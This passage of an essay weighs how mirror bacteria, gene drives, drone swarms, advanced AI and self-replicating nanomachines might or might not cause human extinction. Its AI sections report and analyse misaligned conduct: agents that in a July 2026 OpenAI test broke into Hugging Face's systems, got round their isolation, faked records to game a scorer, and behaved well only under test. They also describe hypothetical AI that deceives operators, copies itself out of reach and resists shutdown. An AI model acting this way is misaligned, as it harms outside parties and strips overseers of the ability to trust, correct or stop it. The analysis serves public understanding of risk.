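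Mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that cut proteins into fragments for immune cells to inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy person's immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would presumably get in the same way. If the immune system barely responded, they could multiply until they killed the host. They might not need to adapt to each host, so a single strain could infect many kinds of animals and plants.

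They would also have fewer natural enemies outside the body. Phages, the viruses that attack bacteria, could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species with few natural predators. Animals could carry them between regions, and people would then repeatedly face infection from their surroundings.

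If this is right, mirror bacteria avoid two of the difficulties that make extinction by a virus hard to imagine. People on a remote island could not wait for the epidemic to end, because the bacteria would still be in the soil after every infected person elsewhere had died. Medicine might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. Infections in crops and livestock would also threaten healthy people's food supply.

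Adamala and 37 colleagues could not rule out deadly infections from mirror bacteria in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", but they did not predict human extinction. A species can survive many such deaths. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the technical report warns mirror bacteria could drive "vulnerable" species to extinction. Humans are not vulnerable in the way that a frog species found in only one valley is. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some people have said mirror cells could "end all life on Earth", which goes well beyond what Adamala and colleagues claimed.

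### Doubts about mirror life

The most specific objections come from a meeting that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025. According to the Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, *Mirror life* (2025), the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from causing disease. Some bacteria, for example, do harm by invading the host's cells, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to enter them. Nobody knows how these effects would balance. But the participants thought that even a little growth could be harmful, because the bacteria would take up oxygen, nutrients and space, much as a cancer does.

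The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that mirror bacteria would also start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients. They could still use nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think that many environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of them. Nobody has shown whether facing fewer threats than their competitors would outweigh having less food in a real field or river, and the whole ecological argument depends on this.

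Some treatment would also be available. The British participants thought that some current antibiotics could clear an infection. The World Health Organization is less hopeful. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that most antibiotics have a handedness of their own, so only a few would work, and the bacteria might become resistant to those. Even a few effective drugs would make extinction less likely if survivors could keep making them.

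Other sceptics think the warning is premature. The Congressional Research Service (2025) told the US Congress that some researchers question sounding alarms and calling for moratoriums before anyone has established that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. The US National Academies found that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. They are right about the evidence, but it makes little sense to wait for a full demonstration, because that would require creating a living mirror bacterium. Researchers can test part of the argument more safely by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues recommend.

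There is at least time to do so. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The British participants expected it to take decades at least and called it "extremely difficult if even possible". Biologists have not yet built an ordinary living cell from scratch, which the participants considered a necessary step.

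### What governments and scientific bodies have done

Official bodies have mostly favoured preventing the creation of mirror organisms while protecting research on mirror molecules. The British participants wanted funders, governments and researchers to prevent replicating mirror organisms from being developed. They opposed a ban on all research because it would also stop work on useful drugs and materials. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and several philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for such work.

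In February 2026 WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm to humans, animals and plants. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March that the ability to develop it was growing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* describes the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The board wants governments to agree on "red lines", perhaps through a global forum, well before anyone can cross them.

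The United States has so far acted through its research budget. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways, if it could seriously harm society. The prohibited research includes creating mirror organisms. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the country would require new legislation.

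Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about consequences. This differs from the purpose rule in the weapons treaties, because a scientist with peaceful aims can still lose funding. The drawback is some uncertainty about what the rules cover. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of this research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Huxiu also reports that about half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It adds that, as of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether any should do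 so now.

RAND's researchers want the United States to seek cooperation with its rivals, especially China, instead of relying on its own rules. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot wait for mirror life to be developed and then manage the harm, because even the first mirror organism might be impossible to contain. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises RAND's strategy, says that some actors might pursue mirror life because they assume it could be a controllable biological weapon. If Adamala and colleagues are right, a state that acted on that assumption would endanger its own population as well as everyone else's.

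### Gene drives

A gene drive would be a very slow way to attack people. Normally a child has an even chance of inheriting a gene variant from a parent who carries one copy. If every couple has two children, a single carrier has one carrier child on average, and the variant does not spread. With a perfect drive, both children inherit it, so the number of carriers doubles with each generation. One of Joy's replicators would pass 8.2 billion copies after 33 doublings. At 25 years to a generation, the same number of doublings would take a gene drive a little over 800 years.

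This is the fastest the drive could spread under these assumptions. The spread would slow as carriers became common, because more of them would have children with each other, and a couple who both carried the drive would still have only two carrier children. By comparison, bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can double 33 times in 11 hours with enough food.

Starting with more people would not help an attacker much. Someone who secretly introduced the drive into a million embryos would save about 20 generations but would still need another 13, or some 325 years. For most of that time the drive would have to leave its carriers healthy and fertile, because a drive that killed them before they had children would disappear with them. Doctors would have centuries to notice it in genetic tests and help carriers avoid passing it on. Annas and colleagues have a separate worry, which does not depend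 on drives, that people with inheritable changes might become a rival species.

Gene drives are a more serious concern in species that breed quickly. An insect with a dozen generations a year could go through 33 generations in under three years. UNIDIR's warning that a drive could change the make-up of an entire population therefore applies much more to insects than to humans. Someone might deliberately use a drive against pollinators, or a drive intended for a pest might spread to a useful population.

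Starving humanity in this way would still be difficult. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves and maize relies on the wind, so losing bees would not end the main cereal harvests. Self-pollination also makes it hard for a gene drive to spread through wheat or rice, and farmers can replace affected seed. A drive normally stays within one species and its close relatives, so an attacker would have to target many crops or pollinators separately. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Schoch-Spana and colleagues say pathogens that destroy food sources could also cause global harm. Such attacks could cause a severe famine, but nobody has explained how they would destroy every food source.

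### How much AI helps

Making a gene drive, mirror life or an engineered pathogen takes skills that few people have. If AI could supply the missing skills, many more people might be able to make one. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It included 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

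The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group succeeded. An analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

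The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. In other respects the trial was easier than real work, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into a complete project.

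Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that many safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they rely on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people learn by doing. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult chemistry, but his bomb killed eight people. A pathogen meant to kill everyone would also have to survive, spread and evade vaccines after its release.

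AI companies also set thresholds for how much help a model may give before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic assesses help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. That threshold matters more for extinction because no known disease combines the traits extinction would require.

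This is a company's judgement of its own product, although outsiders have begun to check such claims. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and called this the first external review of its kind. Homeland Security News Wire's biosecurity news digest, *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, links to the review.

The trial also tested novices, whereas the system card concerns trained scientists. Novices often cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, as Hong and colleagues point out, while trained scientists can correct it and ask better questions. If anyone made a pathogen worse than any in nature, it would probably be a team of experts, and the trial did not test how much AI helps them. The US policy of July 2026 does not cover most purely computational research, including the use of software to design biological agents, but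 it applies once a researcher plans to make the agent.

### The four questions applied

| | Could it kill everyone? | Does anyone make or use it to harm? | Does someone direct it? | Can an outsider tell it from peaceful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Not shown, but not ruled out | States have made biological weapons, though none known to threaten extinction | Only until its release | Often not, because vaccine research can look similar |
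| Mirror bacteria | Unknown; global catastrophe is plausible | No known case; the research began from curiosity and hopes of useful products | Only until they escape or someone releases them | Fairly easily once complete, but the components have peaceful uses |
| Gene drive in humans | Very unlikely, and only over centuries | No known case | Hardly, since it depends on whom people have children with | Probably, by examining the DNA |
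| Gene drive against crops or pollinators | Very unlikely alone; famine is more plausible | No known case; pest control is the usual aim | Only until its release | Not easily, because pest control uses the same method |

A pathogen engineered for an attack is a weapon, and the biological weapons treaty already bans it, whether or not it could kill everyone. Mirror bacteria may be more likely to reach the last survivors, but they would be a poor weapon for anyone who wanted to survive. They are also easier to ban outright than ordinary pathogens, which thousands of laboratories need for medical research. WHO sees few benefits from living mirror organisms that chemists could not get by making the molecules directly. Governments could therefore ban mirror organisms whatever their makers intend, and keep regulating the rest of genetic technology according to purpose and risk.

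## Could advanced AI kill everyone?

An AI could kill everyone only through something physical, such as a pathogen, a missile or a change in the climate. People might use AI to help make such a weapon, a state might let AI direct its forces in a war, or an AI system might act against humans on its own. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three similar pathways to catastrophe and finds that loss of control is most directly linked to extinction.

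### AI as an assistant and AI as a commander

When AI only helps people make a weapon, the danger is mostly that of the weapon itself. The trial with novices tested whether a model might enable more people to build a virus. Even if it does, it can't make the virus reach a research station in Antarctica.

Cyberattacks are an exception, because the software itself does the damage. A blackout lasting months could kill a great many people, since cities depend on electric pumps, refrigerators and payment systems. But more than 600 million people have no electricity at home. They would suffer from the loss of trade, medicine and fertiliser, and many might die, but a cyberattack can't cut off water drawn by hand from a well.

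War is more complicated because it is not always clear who would be fighting. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) distinguishes between a war *enabled* by an artificial superintelligence, in which a state uses it to seek global domination, and a war *directed* by one, in which the superintelligence seeks domination for itself. In an enabled war, other governments can still threaten or negotiate with the government using the superintelligence.

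Carayannis and Draper think the first kind of war could turn into the second. A state that wanted to win would give its AI system access to weapons, military plans and enemy networks, and train it to defeat rivals. If the system later stopped obeying, it would already have most of what it needed to fight its owner. They draw on Turchin and Denkenberger, who argued that any AI with goals affecting the whole Earth would also acquire the goal of defeating possible rivals.

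Defeating rivals is much easier than killing everyone, though, and a state has good reasons to stop at victory. It wants its own people to survive, and usually wants to rule the losers or trade with them. A war enabled by AI would therefore lead to extinction only if it escalated far beyond what either side intended. According to RAND's newsletter, its article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* identifies possible pathways to war but advises readers not to lose sleep over them. Even if the article understates the risk, a big war would still be far from causing human extinction.

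### Drone swarms

Drone swarms are the clearest example of AI built into a weapon. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements, and in a fully autonomous armed swarm, software also selects the targets. An ordinary attack drone usually needs its own pilot and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Drones with software that can fly and aim them need neither, so a few soldiers could launch thousands at once.

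A large enough drone swarm could meet the 1948 definition of a weapon of mass destruction by doing as much damage as an atomic bomb. The Hiroshima bomb killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people. If an army launched 200,000 small drones and half of them each killed one person, 100,000 people would die. Nobody is known to have coordinated that many drones in combat, but Ukraine builds millions a year, so the number is plausible.

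A rule based on that number would be hard to write. Twenty drones are plainly not a weapon of mass destruction, but an army could buy 200,000 separately and join them into a swarm with new software. RAND similarly warns that millions of civilian robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

Drone swarms are poorly suited to killing everyone because drones, like warheads, do not copy themselves. Suppose each drone has an even chance of killing the person it attacks. Killing everyone would then take an average of two drones per person, or about 16.4 billion drones for 8.2 billion people. A country that built four million a year would need about 4,100 years to make that many.

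At $500 each, the drones would cost about $8 trillion, roughly three years of the world's military spending. Building them, moving them and finding people would be harder than paying for them. Small battery-powered drones usually fly for well under an hour, so someone would have to bring them close to every village, ship and mine. People would hide indoors or underground, and armies would bomb the factories.

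Drones would be more dangerous if something else had already killed most of humanity. If a disease left 820,000 survivors, about 1.6 million drones would be enough on the same assumption, and some armies already buy that many. The attacker would still have to find the survivors, and would need factories, fuel and transport after nearly everyone who ran them had died.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

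RAND researchers have examined more systematically how an AI might reach the last survivors. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the team, which included an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

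This is a stricter test than many writers use. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the death of "all or almost all" humans, and presents them as possibilities people can work to avoid. A disaster that left 800,000 people alive would presumably belong in the taxonomy, but would fail RAND's test if the survivors could rebuild the species. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually do so.

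The team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the AI would have to do | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Bring about a launch, then overcome the limits of the weapons themselves | No plausible way to cause extinction |
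| Pathogens | Design, make and release them, then reach isolated survivors | Not shown to be a likely extinction risk, but not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Organise the secret mass production of very strong greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though the role of AI is unclear |

The team considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might include AI models in its nuclear decision-making. An AI might deceive the people in charge, either with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with false technical data that seemed to show an attack. Or, if safeguards weakened, it might get into the control systems through computer networks. The team doubts that any of these would cause extinction, mostly because of the limits of the weapons themselves. Even all the world's warheads would not be enough to target everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland.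 According to Vermeer, detonating them over the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

With pathogens, isolated survivors were again the main obstacle. In one of the team's scenarios, AI-controlled drones spray a virus over populations, but the AI would then need robots or human helpers to attack the communities that had shut themselves off. The people who run power stations and data centres would also be dying, so the team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down.

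The greenhouse gas scenario comes closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet too hot for people, and that industry produces more than that amount of plastic in a year. Heat would also reach places that a virus might miss, such as islands that turn away ships.

This would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. The strongest known greenhouse gases mostly contain fluorine, which industry gets mainly from fluorspar, a mineral of which the world mines only about 9 million tonnes a year. Making 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest of these gases, would take some 480 million tonnes of fluorspar, or more than 50 years of mining at the present rate. It would also be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexpected new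 emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, of about 13,000 tonnes a year. A leak of just 1% from a stockpile of 300 million tonnes would release over 200 times that annual amount. Extinction by this route may be physically possible, but it would take an enormous industry that nobody noticed or that nobody could stop.

RAND also considered combinations. A disease might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, and a small surviving population could be wiped out by the next natural disaster. These are fair reasons not to dismiss a scenario just because it leaves survivors at first, but a combined attack would require the attacker to succeed at two very difficult things.

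In all the scenarios, RAND thought an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last looks furthest away, because data centres depend on miners, chip makers, electricians and repair crews. An AI that killed these workers too early would soon stop working. This dependence protects people only until machines can do those jobs.

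The first requirement is more open to dispute. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intended it, which makes sense for a bombing campaign or a secret gas stockpile. But ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that causes human extinction by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose, indifferent to whether people survive. Humans have wiped out many species in this way by clearing forests for farmland. RAND chose its scenarios from known dangers, so its finding about intent does not settle whether indifference would be enough.

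Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, improving the detection of pandemics and funding AI safety research, but not halting AI. He argues that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up because of a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgement about how much risk the benefits justify, and it doesn't follow from the team's analysis of warheads and gases.

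### The argument from loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country then surrendered. If an AI could take control of humanity by killing a similarly small share of people, it could kill the rest afterwards by any method and over any period, without having to infect every island in one season.

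The argument that humanity could go extinct by losing control of AI starts with what AI may become able to do. Companies are trying to build systems that plan, write software, do research and persuade people better than humans can, and nobody has identified a reason progress must stop at the human level. A system that did all of these better than people would be powerful even without a body, because it could hire workers or trick them into acting for it. The Observatory suggests it might pay them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

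Such a system might also have goals that its makers did not choose. Developers train a model by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals directly, so it may learn to obtain the reward in a way they never wanted. Carayannis and Draper cite the AI theorists Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that having more resources and staying switched on would help a system achieve nearly any goal. On this view, an AI could come into conflict with humans without hating them.

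People would then have to fail to correct it. Today, if a model misbehaves, its developer can retrain it or turn it off. A more capable system might predict this, behave well whenever it was tested, and copy itself to places the developer could not reach. Its owners might also hesitate to switch it off because it made them money or a rival had one too.

The Observatory considers the last step, the killing, the easy one. A government that controls a population can order some people to kill others, or have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext. In a discussion below the article, a defender of the argument adds that an AI that had gained lasting control could take billions of years to do it.

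This is a better argument than one that starts with a secret plague, because it removes RAND's most awkward constraint. But Rotterdam is a poor measure of how little force a takeover needs. The bombing came after four days of fighting an invading army, and the figure of 1,150 omits the soldiers who had already died. The Dutch surrendered with enemy troops in their country and more bombers ready to attack.

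The occupiers then murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which supports the Observatory's claim about how much killing becomes possible once someone has control. Most other Dutch people survived the war because the occupiers were not trying to kill them. So the consequences of losing control depend on what the winner is trying to do. The argument for extinction also has to show that an AI in power would want everyone dead, or would use so much of the planet that nobody could live on it.

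Advanced AI might kill everyone, but nobody knows whether it would. A system pursuing as much energy and material as possible could take over all farmland, leaving people without food. Another might leave a few million people alive because they were useful or did little to get in its way. If those people never regained control of their future, Bostrom would call this an existential catastrophe, but humans would not be extinct.

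Another commenter on the Observatory's article asked for a concrete strategy that an AI could use. The Observatory had already rejected the idea that people could predict a superintelligence's choices from three methods they know. An amateur chess player can likewise be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves. But the amateur's confidence comes from records of thousands of games, and there are no records of superintelligences trying to take over a planet.

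### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the steps would follow in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal". They use the word to mean that people will adopt AI, adapt to it and regulate it over decades, as they did with earlier inventions, and will remain in control. It does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

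*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a technique from its use in products and the spread of those products through society. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, the AI code editor was a product, and people are now starting to make simple apps for themselves. He sees a big gap between models and products, and thinks testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful. A model can do well on a medical exam years before hospitals work out how to use it safely.

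Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A system may be very good at planning and still have no access to a bank account, a laboratory or a power grid. They argue that it will have to perform reliably in less important settings before an organisation gives it that access. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, no company will put it in charge of a factory. Organisations can also limit what each system can access, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down.

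Physical limits would also slow an AI down. A drug trial takes years however quickly someone designs the drug, and a new chip factory needs land, machinery and trained staff. A hostile AI would need a great deal of such construction to replace the people it depends on, and much of it would happen in public view.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies. A chain reaction, for example, also starts gradually. The reply agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions, but because it considers AI dangerous enough that countries must not slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks.

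Others question whether institutions will keep slowing the deployment of AI. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones with fewer of the usual obstacles so that they can deploy AI faster. dkalish thinks profit and the race between the two countries could have the same effect in reality. People under pressure can drop rules and habits more easily than they can shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

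The sharpest disagreement is about deception. Trying out a system in unimportant jobs reveals a fault only if the fault appears there, and people who worry about loss of control argue that a capable system might hide it until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem, for developers to look for and fix during development and use. They may be right about systems that people can still examine and understand, but nobody has shown that such checks would work on a system much more capable than its examiners.

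Their reply is most convincing about the means to kill. Building robots that could run the world's mines and power stations would take years, and the public could hardly miss it. The reply is less convincing about software, which can move between countries in seconds and may gain access without anyone's permission.

### The record of 2026

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on that last point. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had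 meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined in, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of an agent's actions, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents hoped to fool a scoring check that OpenAI had never switched on.

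According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and the main model was one OpenAI used internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

The attack supports two steps of the argument from loss of control. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, and they worked together for days to get around its restrictions. The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that systems will have power only after people grant it, since no one at Hugging Face had agreed to give the agents access, and the agents used credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet.

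*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, offers a less dramatic reading. The company warns against inflated claims but still advises businesses to take the incident seriously. Better controls might well have stopped the attack, which fits the view that AI is a technology people can learn to manage. But the controls mattered only because the agents tried to get past them. That makes the incident different from a governance failure such as a badly locked chemical store, because chemicals don't try to get out.

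None of this shows that the agents would kill people. They were trying to get a passing score, and their messages about faking transcripts concerned the automatic scorer and included no plan to deceive humans. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The agents also had far less independence than RAND thought an AI would need to cause human extinction. They ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, and many stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not discover.

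On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general aim. In tests by experts, Astra took over a computer through a hardened web browser that had opened a single file.

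OpenAI's "Critical" threshold measures skill at breaking into computers, not danger to human survival. That skill bears on RAND's second requirement, control over physical systems, because computers run chemical plants and power grids. But a person who breaks into a chemical plant's network still has to make the plant produce something deadly, in enormous amounts, without the staff noticing, and the threshold does not measure the ability to do that.

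OpenAI separates the danger that malicious people will use Astra from the danger that Astra will take unauthorised action itself. After the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, the company built tests in which a model could either attempt a nearly impossible task or break into the systems around it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the break-in in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that a more capable model need not be more likely to take unauthorised action. But these are OpenAI's own tests in a simulated setting, and Astra may have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

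The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the attack, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents did some of this clumsily, planning for days and tampering with records, but they never found a general way to beat the scorer. Their actions make loss of control more plausible, but whether it would lead to extinction is about as uncertain as before.

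### Four questions for each route

The answers differ so much between the three routes that "AI" is too broad a subject for the test.

| | Could it kill everyone? | Does anyone make or use it to harm? | Does someone direct it? | Can an outsider tell it from peaceful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people make weapons | Only if the weapon could | The user does; the developer usually does not | Yes, the user | Rarely, because the same model serves both |
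| AI that a state directs in war, including drone swarms | Very unlikely with drones alone; a wider war could be a global catastrophe | Yes | Yes, while it obeys | Often for an armed drone, but not for its software |
| AI that acts against humans by itself | Not shown, but not ruled out for a superintelligence | Its makers need not intend any harm | No | Not reliably, because a dangerous system might behave well under test |

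An armed drone swarm is clearly a weapon, but its destructive power grows only as fast as its owner can build drones. An uncontrolled superintelligence is the strongest candidate for causing human extinction, but it would be the least like a weapon. A ban that defines weapons by their purpose would therefore cover the swarm but, as Miotti's argument implies, not the superintelligence.

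## Could nanotechnology kill everyone?

Drones are a poor means of extinction partly because they do not copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a molecular assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that would follow coded instructions to build things by putting molecules in place. Given instructions for building an assembler, it could copy itself. Joy's fear of grey goo came from this book.

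### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the passage in which Drexler worked out how fast such machines could multiply. He assumed a replicator of a billion atoms, more than six times what he thought it would need, and supposed that it could place a million atoms a second. It would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The two machines would then build two more, the four would build another four, and so on. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for 36 doublings:

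2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

If they were made mostly of carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, far less than a grain of rice. If they kept doubling, they would weigh more than a tonne about eight hours later. After 30 hours in all, they would outweigh all life on Earth combined.

Drexler's result assumes that the first machine sits in a bottle of chemicals that supplies its materials and energy, so it never has to find or digest anything. A real bottle would run out long before 30 hours had passed. The calculation also assumes that every copy works. If half of the new copies were defective, 36 rounds would produce about 2.2 million working machines instead of 69 billion. Drexler based the copying speed on fast enzymes and on how quickly a very short arm can move back and forth. If each copy took a day instead of 1,000 seconds, 36 doublings would take about five weeks.

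Some bacteria double almost as fast as Drexler's machine without consuming the world, because they run out of food and each kind can digest only certain things. To do so, grey goo would have to live outdoors and eat nearly everything. Drexler thought tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, but his arithmetic is not evidence that anyone could build them.

### What would slow a replicator down

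Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that the simplest plausible replicator would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying speed were the only limit, the replicator and its copies could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

To kill everyone, self-replicating nanomachines would first have to spread around the planet. Freitas assumed that they would drift at about the average wind speed, 10 metres a second. They would then take about a month to reach everywhere from a single release site, but 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Machines released by accident from one laboratory would therefore spread much more slowly than those released from many sites in a well-prepared attack.

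Rock contains very little carbon or usable energy, so the replicators would have to get both from living things. Some existing designs also called for far more sulphur than organisms contain. Freitas calculated that gathering enough could make copying up to 41 times slower, though better designs might need less sulphur.

Freitas thought waste heat would be the tightest limit. Building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning three kilograms of coal. If the replicators kept the Earth's average surface temperature to about 27°C, heat would start to slow them once they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. If they added only 4°C to global warming, which he thought was close to the smallest rise climatologists could detect at once, they would need about 20 months. Faster replicators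 would release heat faster, so satellites could spot them sooner.

Heat would only slow the replicators, however, and it would kill people long before the machines stopped. By Freitas's figures, replicators that heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water could complete their final doubling in about 12 days. The 20 months are therefore useful only as a warning to someone who can destroy the machines. The calculation also depends on the 100 megajoules. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, which would cut the 12 days to about 17 minutes, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

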